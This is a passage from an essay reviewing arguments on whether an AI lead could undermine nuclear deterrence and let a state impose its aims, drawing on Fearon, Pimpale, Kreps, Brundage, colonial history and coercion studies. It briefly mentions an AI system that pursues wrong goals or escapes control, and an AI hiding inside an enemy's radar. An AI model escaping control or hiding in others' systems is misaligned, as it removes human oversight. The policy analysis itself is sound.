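The other reason comes from computer science. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra sensors rule out some arrangements, but the computation needed to fit all the readings together can grow much faster than the number of readings. If each of 50 objects may be a real launcher or a decoy, there are over a quadrillion combinations, and ten more objects multiply that number by 1,024. A clever program doesn't have to check them one by one, but Geist argues that for the hardest cases no method would finish in time to be useful. Fearon reports that Geist thinks this may hold even for quantum computers.

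Lin sees two gaps in this argument. The result applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer may also take far less computing than a perfect one. This could make AI very useful in an ordinary battle, where finding most of the enemy's tanks is enough. An approximate answer helps much less with a disarming strike, because the enemy can still fire any launchers it misses.

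AI also helps the side that is hiding. Geist and Blumenthal wrote in *Military Deception* (2019) that misdirection appeared to be beating detection. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) cites Geist's phrase "fog of war machine" for AI that produces confusion instead of removing it. The defender has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess at them. Lin gives earlier examples of countermeasures. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew low, jammed the signals and dropped reflective strips called chaff. When anti-missile systems appeared, missile builders put several warheads and decoys on each missile.

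### Stopping the weapons after launch

Fearon considers perfect missile defence even harder than a splendid first strike. Hypersonic missiles and warheads that travel partly in orbit can change course at random, so no computer can predict their path. An attacker that fears an AI will take over a missile in flight can load the target before launch and cut off all contact with it, though Fearon calls this dangerous.

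A state could also deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Drug smugglers get large cargoes past determined border police, and Fearon asks why a state could not do the same with small nuclear devices. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields, and underwater drones could carry warheads to a port. An AI-run surveillance system might catch such attempts, but it would have to catch all of them. Goldstein and Salib describe a cruder threat, in which a weaker state hides a nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threatens to detonate it if the state faces destruction. A missile shield could not stop the explosion, which might trigger a nuclear winter if it were large enough.

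### The case that AI could expose nuclear forces

Several specialists think finding nuclear forces is already getting easier. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, who wrote in 2021 that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, were making even mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear weapons, argued that AI could make finding mobile launchers faster and cheaper, and that an attacker could then destroy them with conventional weapons.

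The most detailed recent argument that an AI lead could undermine nuclear deterrence is Pimpale (2026), *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that a disarming strike is close to impossible today, but thinks the obstacle has been money, not physics. If AI makes military hardware ten times cheaper to design and build by the mid-2030s, the country leading in AI could afford several enormous projects at once.

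Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow any submarine found. The same radar satellites could track trucks that carry missiles, and tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit would shoot down any surviving missiles after launch. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, and Pimpale estimates tens of thousands of deaths instead of millions, which might weaken leaders' moral reluctance to strike. Missiles launched from submarines on low, fast paths could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the victim little time to respond.

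The argument depends on relative cost. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The side building missiles wins easily. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender gains the advantage, and the rival cannot regain it by building more missiles.

Pimpale reports that at two American rocket companies, research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production and launches 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research, administration and sales free, costs would still be between a third and a half of today's level. A tenfold cut would also require production to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale thinks this is possible because many parts are expensive mainly to design and test. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost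 over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

Decoys could cancel out even a tenfold saving on interceptors. If a missile released nine cheap decoys that the defence could not distinguish from the warhead, the defence would need ten interceptors. At $100,000 each, they would cost as much as the missile.

The outlook for submarines is the least certain part of this view. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the United States' new Columbia-class submarines had entered service, the world would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. They point to sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance a steel hull causes, which better superconductors would make easier to use at sea. They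 also say that no one has confirmed an AI-made breakthrough in those materials, and the tenfold figure is an assumption. Goldstein and Salib reply that physics limits how far engine noise carries through churning water, but that limit does not apply to detection by magnetism or radar.

Both sides agree that a defender would respond, so speed matters most. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that states have kept their deterrents safe because progress was slow enough for them to adapt, and that AI research could put one state decades ahead before its rivals had upgraded anything. But the leader would still have to launch satellites and build interceptors by the thousand. Its rivals could see this and start by adding decoys and better hiding places.

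### What partial gains would do in a crisis

Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against today's forces. He does not expect a leader to attempt one outside a crisis, because few political goals would be worth the remaining risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. If one side might lose most of its missiles by waiting, it has a reason to strike first. The other side knows this, which gives it more reason to strike first too.

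States could reduce that fear with measures that create other dangers. Pimpale expects countries to build more warheads and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. Launching that early keeps missiles from being destroyed on the ground but leaves little time to discover a false alarm. Goldstein and Salib consider letting more people order a launch, so that a country could still retaliate if its president were assassinated, or building a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Both would make retaliation more certain but also raise the risk of a launch that nobody in charge wanted. The most serious objection to relying on countermeasures is that they could preserve deterrence against AI while making an accidental launch more likely.

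### From ability to power

Nuclear weapons limit what a state can do with military superiority. The adoption argument concerns an earlier stage, when a government has a powerful AI system and must still turn it into wealth or military strength. Jacob Stokes, a specialist on China at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is near or already exists. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists five ways in which it could shift power between the United States and China:

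- faster economic growth and greater capacity to produce goods
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- an AI system that pursues the wrong goals or escapes control on a large scale
- the political effects that follow from all this

The fourth item means that a country could lose power by building AGI. Stokes says that none of the five would automatically turn AGI into dominance. The system has to do something valuable more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes the conversion may not work at all.

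Fearon argues that a country needs more than good ideas from AI to gain military power. If an AI designs an excellent drone swarm, the government still needs factories, suppliers and thousands of small production decisions, and its armed forces need to reorganise around the weapon. A more intelligent adviser cannot simply calculate the right plan, because the people involved want different things and know things they do not share. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that this depends more on the country's government and society than on the AI. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, also thinks that how well a military adopts a technology matters more than the technology itself, and that an unprepared military could not make use of what is available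 to it.

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but which people still think of as ordinary tools. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years and changing how drugs are tested requires reforming institutions.

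They also question whether AI will automate its own research as quickly as the argument for a runaway lead requires. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is a useful test of one step in the argument, but it covers only the agents of 2026, and the researchers plan to repeat it with better ones.

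Slow adoption protects less against some attacks than others. The "normal technology" researchers themselves point out, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that someone who wants to cause harm does not have to wait for organisations to change. A small team of hackers can use a new model the day it gets access. But a disarming strike or the conquest of a country needs ships, factories and trained crews, so the adoption argument is much stronger for these.

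### A better mind against an unpredictable enemy

Even a state that had adopted AI throughout its armed forces would sometimes lose. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, explains this using game theory, the mathematical study of strategy. A player who always makes the best-looking move is easy to predict, so good players vary their moves at random. Suppose a general can attack along either of two roads and the enemy can defend only one. If the general chooses by tossing a coin in private, even the most intelligent defender will pick the wrong road half the time. If the general chooses at random among four roads, the defender will be wrong three-quarters of the time.

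Weisiger's example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come, but they took an enormous risk. If the Allied generals had understood sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been a gamble.

Random choice has limits as a defence. Fearon claims only that AI cannot know the choice before the order goes out. Once troops start to move, good sensors and fast machines could let the opponent detect the choice and respond quickly. Pruet and colleagues also describe traps, moves that look attractive until someone thinks many steps ahead. A side that can plan much further than its opponent could set traps the opponent cannot see, and choosing at random does not help when both options are bad.

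Weisiger gives another reason to expect slow fighting with heavy losses. In Ukraine both sides countered drones with jamming and simple nets, and weapons seldom last long near the front. An army with AGI would have to replace its equipment constantly, so the speed of its factories would limit its success. Production is a real constraint today, but it would matter less if AI expanded industry as much as people who predict explosive growth expect.

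### Whom the nuclear argument leaves exposed

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear states care about many places that they would not risk their own cities to defend. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. They think a country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but might lose the power to fight elsewhere. For instance, the United States probably could not threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state with a large lead in AI could then fight more proxy wars, even if the risk of all-out nuclear war did not rise much.

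The auction works the same way. If an island is worth 10 units to A and only 5 to B, A can outbid B, and better conventional weapons let A take the island without bidding. Fearon agrees that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize such marginal territory, and compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Taiwan is the most dangerous case because American forces in the region are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and China could use better targeting to disable them at the start of an attack.

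Fearon guesses that if several states had AGI, it would favour the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground under fire from more accurate weapons. This would be little help to a state without AI against an enemy that has it. Even if the side with AI won on the battlefield, it might not gain political control, a problem the United States had in Iraq and Afghanistan.

An exposed state could also seek its own nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks AGI might eventually make it easier to obtain nuclear weapons, or at least radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. More governments could then deter an invasion, but more could also start a nuclear war.

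## The view that AI will make states richer, better informed and less warlike

Nuclear weapons and slow adoption might limit what a state could win with an AI lead, and some more hopeful writers think AI could also remove some of the reasons for fighting. Rendall and colleagues mainly warn against an AI race, but they also set out the case that economic growth might end most scarcity, that AI might help governments understand each other and monitor arms agreements, and that states might gain a way to make promises they cannot break. These claims address three of the obstacles to peace in Fearon's account: the value of the disputed good, the secrets each side keeps and the lack of anyone to enforce a bargain.

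### Enough for everyone

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) imagined humanity suddenly having a thousand times as many resources. Fighting over them would look silly, because cooperation would be a safer way to become much better off. In an essay of the same title, Drexler (2024) argued that this holds even if dividing the resources is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss.

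A simple example shows why this could be true. Suppose states A and B each have 50 units of wealth, and AI is about to multiply the total. They can split the new total equally or fight over it. If they fight, the loser keeps its original 50 and the winner takes the rest. Suppose also that a government values each doubling of its wealth equally. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives A 50,000 units, or about ten doublings, while victory gives it 99,950, or about eleven. A should therefore fight only if its chance of winning is above about ten in eleven, even ignoring the damage from war.

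| Growth in total wealth | A's wealth after an equal split | A's wealth if it wins a war | Chance of winning A needs before it should fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100 | 150 | 63% |
| 10 times | 500 | 950 | 78% |
| 100 times | 5,000 | 9,950 | 87% |
| 1,000 times | 50,000 | 99,950 | 91% |

Better ideas alone would not produce the thousandfold rise in the bottom row. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Technology raised average incomes by about 1 per cent a year over the last century, so a century of progress at that rate would multiply them by about 2.7. A thousandfold rise would need robots that build more robots, and a great deal of energy to run them.

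The table also assumes that governments want wealth for its own sake. A government that cared only about its share of the total should fight whenever its chance of winning was above 50 per cent, no matter how much the total grew. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* follows the political scientist John Mearsheimer in assuming that states seek relative power, though it counts American and European policy towards China in the 1990s and 2000s as an exception. Governments have a practical reason to care about their share, because an economy a thousand times larger could build a thousand times as many warheads.

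### What growth cannot multiply

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that AI cannot end scarcity. Rendall and colleagues cite this work as the opposing view. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) examines goods that growth cannot make more plentiful, using a term the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in 1976. Tyssedal defines positional goods as scarce goods whose supply cannot be increased much, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

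Some of these goods are physically scarce, such as beautiful landscapes and paintings by old masters. Others are scarce for social reasons. A status symbol loses its value once everyone has one, and a leader who shares the job with ten others enjoys it less. When more people want such a good than can have it, growth does not help them, because either the good becomes crowded or richer buyers bid up its price. In Hirsch's example, people compete for good jobs by spending more and more years in education, though the number of good jobs stays the same.

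Hirsch wrote about suburbs and careers, but his idea also applies to many disputes between states. Only one state can be the most powerful in the world. If the United States and China each became ten times richer, each could spend ten times as much on weapons without either moving up in rank.

Hirsch's idea also helps to show which disputes abundance could calm. A fixed supply matters little if there is a good substitute, so a state that wants a neighbour's oilfield might be content with cheap solar power. A government that wants to rule a particular people or control a particular holy city has no substitute. Fearon would reply that states can usually compensate each other with money, and rich states would have more to offer, but it would also take more money to tempt them.

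Land that has no religious meaning could become more valuable too. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects AI to make design, analysis and prediction very cheap, while land, energy, physical resources and human time remain limited. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that physical space is likely to rise in value as the economy grows, because nobody can make more of it. In Fearon's model, a more valuable prize narrows the bargaining range unless the losses from war grow as fast. Those losses might keep pace, since rich countries have more to lose from bombing, and some research finds that rising incomes make war less likely. Abundance is therefore most likely to ease disputes over things that factories can make or replace.

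### Forecasts and secrets

AI could also make war less likely by helping governments agree on who would win. In Fearon's model, a deal exists as long as the two sides' estimates of A's chance of victory differ by no more than their combined losses from war. In the earlier example the estimates were 0.8 and 0.5, too far apart for combined losses of 0.25. If better forecasts moved the estimates to 0.7 and 0.6, A would insist on at least 0.6 of the good and B would concede up to 0.75, so the two could settle. The forecasts could be wrong and still allow a deal, as long as they were close enough to each other.

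The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a similar argument in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks most crises escalate because governments misread each other's signals and intentions. AGI could simulate the economic effects of sanctions, how a blockade would affect the blockaded country, or the chance that a fight between proxies would spread. Governments and companies would run their own simulations but agree on common methods for testing them and reporting the results, since she does not expect governments to accept one system run by the United Nations. Kreps thinks the sameness that people often complain about in AI writing and art would be useful here, because rivals would start from similar estimates of what a move would lead to.

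Some evidence suggests that better surveillance makes serious conflict less likely. In 2021 the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to get into military disputes with many casualties. This supports the argument only weakly, because satellites also make surprise attacks harder, which may explain the result instead of better estimates of the balance of power. Countries with satellites also differ from other countries in many ways.

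Once satellites can photograph its army, a government also has more reason to put its secret advantages where cameras cannot see them, for example in hacking tools. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in a 2008 model that even states that begin with no secrets may choose to create some, by arming unpredictably and hiding their military programmes. They do this because a rival that is unsure of their strength may offer a better deal, and better forecasting does not remove that motive.

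AI might offer a way around this, even for a secret like Japan's war plan of 1904. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could look at both sides' secrets, work out a deal, report only the deal and forget the rest. Both governments would have to be sure that the system leaked nothing and favoured neither side. The system would also need a way to check what they told it, since a government could lie to it about its army as easily as to a diplomat. It would do nothing about leaders who want a war for domestic reasons, such as rallying a discontented public.

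### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps also argues that a faster race to AGI could be safer than a slow one, because she thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before full AGI arrives, which she expects in 15 to 30 years. Much of a rival's progress in AI consists of private code and data. This worsens what the political scientist Robert Jervis described as the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe because they cannot tell defence from preparation for an attack. Kreps's example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

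She would rather shorten the uncertain period, provided that governments can follow each other's progress. She thinks published test results, the size of data centres and some information about each model would be enough to keep expectations realistic, so governments would not need to publish their code or admit inspectors everywhere.

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in the next chapter that speed is the danger, because companies that fear falling behind test less. He reports that outside testers now get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expects governments to face the same pressure as they adopt AI for military use.

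Brundage also thinks speed makes war more likely. The superpowers took many years to develop the ideas, talks and habits that made the Cold War fairly stable, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, too fast for rivals to develop such habits before one of them felt it had to strike first. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

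Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed. A fast, secret race would shorten the uncertain period but squeeze the shift in power into fewer years. She grants that openness is hard to achieve. A state that disclosed its progress while its rival hid its own could lose out, and she thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy. Brundage's evidence about companies shows that competition weakens safety testing, but it is less useful for judging whether governments would hide their progress.

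Brundage and Kreps also disagree about timing. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so shortening it would gain little. Amodei's statement that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies fits Brundage's timetable better than Kreps's.

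### Promises that cannot be taken back

Commitment problems are the hardest obstacle for this view, because they can cause war even between states with no secrets. In the earlier example, A's coming superintelligence would have cut B's share to 0.15, less than the 0.25 B could expect from fighting at once. Suppose A could irrevocably commit now to taking no more than 0.6. Peace would then give B at least 0.4 every year, so B would have no reason to attack. A would gain too, because it could keep 0.6 in peace but expect only 0.5 from a war now.

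The two sides would have to make this deal before anyone knows who will win the race, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. Until then, both may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

AI could help detect cheating. Brundage thinks inspectors could begin with computing power, because few companies make advanced chips. He would model the system on the agencies that check nuclear and chemical facilities. But inspectors might not know who really controls a data centre or what it is computing. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military systems are often nearly identical and inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. A treaty without inspection can fail badly, as the ban on biological weapons did when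 the Soviet Union broke it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the more ambitious proposal that machines carry out the treaty. Two countries could build its limits into the software that runs their automated forces, or a third party's AI could enforce it. This would work only under several difficult conditions. Each side would have to confirm that the software it inspected was the same software running in the other's weapons, and that the other had no secret forces outside the system. The software would have to interpret vague terms as both sides intended and prevent either government from hacking it, replacing it or switching it off. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* is pessimistic about this because a state could develop and test an AI without anyone noticing, whereas a missile test is visible from far away. A sufficiently advanced AI might also hide inside an enemy's radar or communications.

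A state could use the same technology to make threats. Suppose A holds 0.6 of the good, its chance of winning a war is 0.6, and the losses are as before, so a war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. A threat to fight for more would be a bluff, because A does better keeping its 0.6 than fighting. But if A programs its forces to attack automatically unless B raises A's share to 0.74, the threat is no longer a bluff, and B does better to accept the remaining 0.26 than to fight a war worth 0.25.

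B could protect itself by programming its forces to fight rather than accept any demand that would leave it with less than 0.4. If B did this first and A knew, A would have no reason to make the demand. If both states programmed their forces at the same time, or one kept its program secret, the machines would start a war that neither government wanted. Each government would therefore want to commit first, and neither could back down if a sensor gave a false alarm. A tool that makes promises permanent could do as much harm as good unless states agreed on which commitments to allow.

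### What has to happen on the way

The hopeful view describes how states might behave after AI has made them richer and better informed, or has given them ways to make binding commitments. They would first have to get through the years in which power is shifting. Suppose states A and B split a combined wealth of 100 equally, and AI raises the total to 1,000, of which B has only 100. B is twice as rich, but its share has fallen from half to a tenth, and its chance of winning a war has probably fallen too. Its government might reasonably fear that A would later take what B has left.

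Tools for enforcing agreements may also come too late, because an AI good enough to police a treaty between automated armies might belong to the same generation as the AI that upsets the balance between them. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that a very fast takeoff would probably make war less likely, because the weaker state could do little to stop it. But it also warns that states with unchecked power have rarely been benign, so even if peace held, the weaker state would have no assurance of sharing the gains.

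Supporters of the hopeful view therefore have to show that growth would reach both sides, and that the weaker side could be confident, before the balance of power shifted, that it would keep its share.

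## Does a lead in technology let a state impose its aims?

How much a weaker state has to fear depends on what a stronger one could take from it. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as an example of a technical lead. The coalition won, but it had to fight because Iraq refused an ultimatum to leave Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. A lead in technology has helped far more with winning battles than with ruling people or getting a government to change its policy.

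### Colonial conquest

Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914. The historian Daniel Headrick attributed much of this expansion to technology in *The Tools of Empire* (1981), a narrative history of a few inventions. Steamboats let European forces travel up rivers against the current. In 1842, during the First Opium War, British steamers towed warships up the Yangtze and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China's government then ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to trade and paid an indemnity.

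Disease was a greater obstacle to Europeans in West Africa than any army. In the 1820s and 1830s, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year. In 1854, a steamer went up the Niger with a crew that took quinine daily, and all the Europeans on board came back alive. Better guns overcame armed resistance. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern rifles killed about 10,000 men and lost about 50.

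Headrick's book mostly covers successes, so it cannot show how often states with a similar lead in technology failed. The best-known failure is Italy's in Ethiopia. The Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, bought rifles and cannon from European suppliers, and in 1896 his much larger army routed the Italians at Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence the same year.

*Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), by the economic historian Philip Hoffman, seeks to explain how Europeans came to have better guns. It uses a mathematical model of a tournament, in which rulers spend money on war to win a prize and learn better methods as they fight. They learn fastest if they fight often, can raise large sums, rely on gunpowder and can easily copy their rivals. Hoffman compared western Europe with China, Japan, India, Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and found that only western Europe met all these conditions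 for centuries. By his estimate, the effective rate of fire of a French infantryman rose about tenfold between 1600 and 1750.

J. C. Sharman argued in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that before about 1800 Europeans seldom had a military advantage on land in Asia or Africa, and depended on local rulers and soldiers. Most of the soldiers who conquered India for Britain were Indian. His argument applies less to the late 19th century, when Europeans had far better weapons. Even then, colonial governments needed local people to collect taxes and keep order.

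### Holding territory

States have become worse at defeating guerrillas even as their weapons have improved. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, collected 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They counted a state as the winner only if it made no political concessions. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. Before 1918, states with a larger share of the world's military and economic strength were more likely to win, but after that the link disappeared.

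Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanisation makes armies worse at defeating guerrillas. Armies of the 19th century took their food from the places where they fought, so soldiers dealt with local people every day and learned who was quarrelling with whom. A modern army brings its own fuel and spare parts and meets few of the people it is trying to control. It struggles to tell guerrillas from civilians, punishes the wrong people and drives others to join the enemy. Among 167 wars after 1917, the expected chance of victory was about 50 per cent lower for the most mechanised quarter of armies than for the least mechanised, with a wide margin of error of 7 to 89 per cent.

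The main objection is that many other things changed in the same period. Nationalism spread, and more states were willing to arm their neighbours' rebels. In the same analysis, being a foreign occupier cut the chance of victory by 59 per cent, and facing insurgents who had outside aid and a refuge across the border cut it by 87 per cent. Armies also became mechanised for reasons that may be linked to losing, and no statistical control can fully separate these causes.

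AI could give an occupying army some of the local information that mechanised forces lack. The army could use it to translate conversations, search phone records and follow suspects from camera to camera. If Lyall and Wilson are right that this lack of information causes defeat, AI would help more than better tanks. But it would not reduce nationalism or stop a neighbouring government from helping the insurgents, and software that quickly identified the wrong people would worsen the army's difficulty in telling insurgents from civilians.

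### Getting a government to change its policy

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In that time the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had supplied the city for almost a year.

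The American nuclear monopoly is a single case, and it was weaker than it sounds. The historian David Alan Rosenberg counted nine American bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. The United States also never told the Soviet Union to leave eastern Europe or face a nuclear attack. The episode is better evidence that American leaders saw no good way to use their advantage than that the Soviet Union would have defied an open threat.

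In *Standoffs* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened to use force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to fight, so the 1990 ultimatum to Iraq counted as a failure. Nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. Against countries without nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. After accounting for conventional strength, the stakes and past conflicts, Sechser and Fuhrmann could not distinguish the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers from chance.

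Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the limits of nuclear weapons, which can destroy cities but cannot capture a town or free a hostage. Using them would also bring sanctions and isolation, and a state making a demand is seldom fighting for its survival, so its threat to use them is hard to believe. The United States could not frighten North Korea into returning the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran into releasing the embassy hostages in 1979, though neither concession would have done much harm to the other government's security.

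Success rates can hide an advantage, though, because strong states may ask for more. In an example from the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, a strong state demands 90 per cent of a disputed good, a weak one demands 30 per cent, and each gets its way half the time. The strong state therefore gains three times as much with the same success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states made demands over territory or leadership 51 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for other states. This answers the objection that nuclear states pick harder issues, but it does not show how much of each disputed good they asked for.

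Matthew Kroenig, however, studied 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to prevail, a result he defended in another post on Duck of Minerva. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85 per cent of the crises in the collection he used contain no coercive threat. The collection counts the rescue of hostages in the Congo in 1964 as an American victory over the Soviet Union, which had only protested. Sechser and Fuhrmann's own study has a similar problem, because ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley pointed this out in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, and it could distort any comparison with other states.

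Downes and Glaser (2024) make the chief objection in *Compelling with the Bomb*. They argue that in most of the 210 episodes nobody threatened to use a nuclear weapon, so the success rates cannot show whether nuclear threats work. They found only ten demands since 1945 that were backed by such a threat, of which about 30 per cent succeeded. The successes they count are Japan's surrender in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

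Downes and Glaser also explain why known advantages seldom decide a crisis. A government that knows its rival is stronger usually gives way early or avoids the dispute, so those that stand firm tend to care a great deal about what is at stake. A surprise weapon can change the result because the target did not allow for it. By this reasoning, an AI capability kept secret until a crisis could have more effect than a lead everyone knew about. But in their clearest case of surprise, Japan in 1945, the target was already losing the war, and the Soviet Union attacked it in the same week.

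AI could also avoid the main weakness of nuclear threats, which is that they are hard to believe. A state's threat to attack a disputed island with better drones or targeting is easier to believe because it can do so without destroying the island. The nuclear record is a closer guide to threats of mass destruction, such as a cyberattack on an entire country's electricity supply.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

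Military advantage also depends on an economy that can pay for it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains more than the country that invents it. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use, such as electricity or computing. Ding studied Britain's rise in the first Industrial Revolution, the United States' rise before 1914, and Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the late 20th century.

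In the late 19th century Germany led the most advanced industry of the day, chemicals. It had the best chemical laboratories and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States pulled ahead in productivity, and Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into precise shapes.

American gunmakers had used machine tools to make interchangeable parts. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and later cars then bought similar machines and hired people who knew how to run them. In 1864 the engineer William Sellers proposed a standard screw thread, and after the navy and the railways adopted it, parts from different firms fitted together. Colleges founded with federal land grants trained thousands of ordinary mechanical engineers. The United States had fewer eminent scientists than Germany but more firms that could put the new methods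 to use.

If AI follows this pattern, a country whose hospitals, factories and armed forces all use good models will gain more than one that has the best model and uses it in a few places. Pruet and colleagues similarly compare AI with electricity, which factories first used simply to replace a central steam engine. They also suggest that governments may be far behind in learning to use existing AI.

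One reply is that Ding's three cases each unfolded over decades. An AI that could reorganise a firm or design a production line would speed its own adoption, which earlier technologies could not do. The inventor can also decide who gets the technology, as the United States tries to do with chips, though rivals can copy a model in months, far faster than they could copy an industrial economy. Ding's argument also concerns economic power, which does not automatically become military power. In 1914 the United States had the world's largest economy but a regular army of only about 100,000 men, and it had little influence over whether Europe went to war.

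### Drones in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan fought a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The region lay inside Azerbaijan's legal borders, but its population was Armenian and Armenian forces had held it since the 1990s. Turkish TB2 drones, and Israeli Harop drones that dive onto their targets, helped destroy Armenian air defences, artillery and more than 200 tanks. Armenia's prime minister signed a ceasefire that gave up much of the territory. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest in a single day, and more than 100,000 Armenians, almost the whole population, fled.

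Azerbaijan won its battles, changed Armenia's policy and kept the land. Because the population fled, Azerbaijan had no hostile civilians to govern, so it avoided the problem that defeated many of the armies in Lyall and Wilson's data. But Azerbaijan also had three times as many people as Armenia, plenty of oil money and Turkish support, and its infantry took the key town of Shusha on foot. People flew the TB2s by remote control, so the war is better evidence about a lead in drones than about a lead in AI.

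In Ukraine both sides use drones and AI. Ukrainian forces use software to combine reports from drones, satellites and soldiers into a shared map of targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that software that steers a drone over the last part of its flight raises its hit rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, because jamming the pilot's signal no longer stops it. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit takes fewer than one and a half drones on average, down from almost seven.

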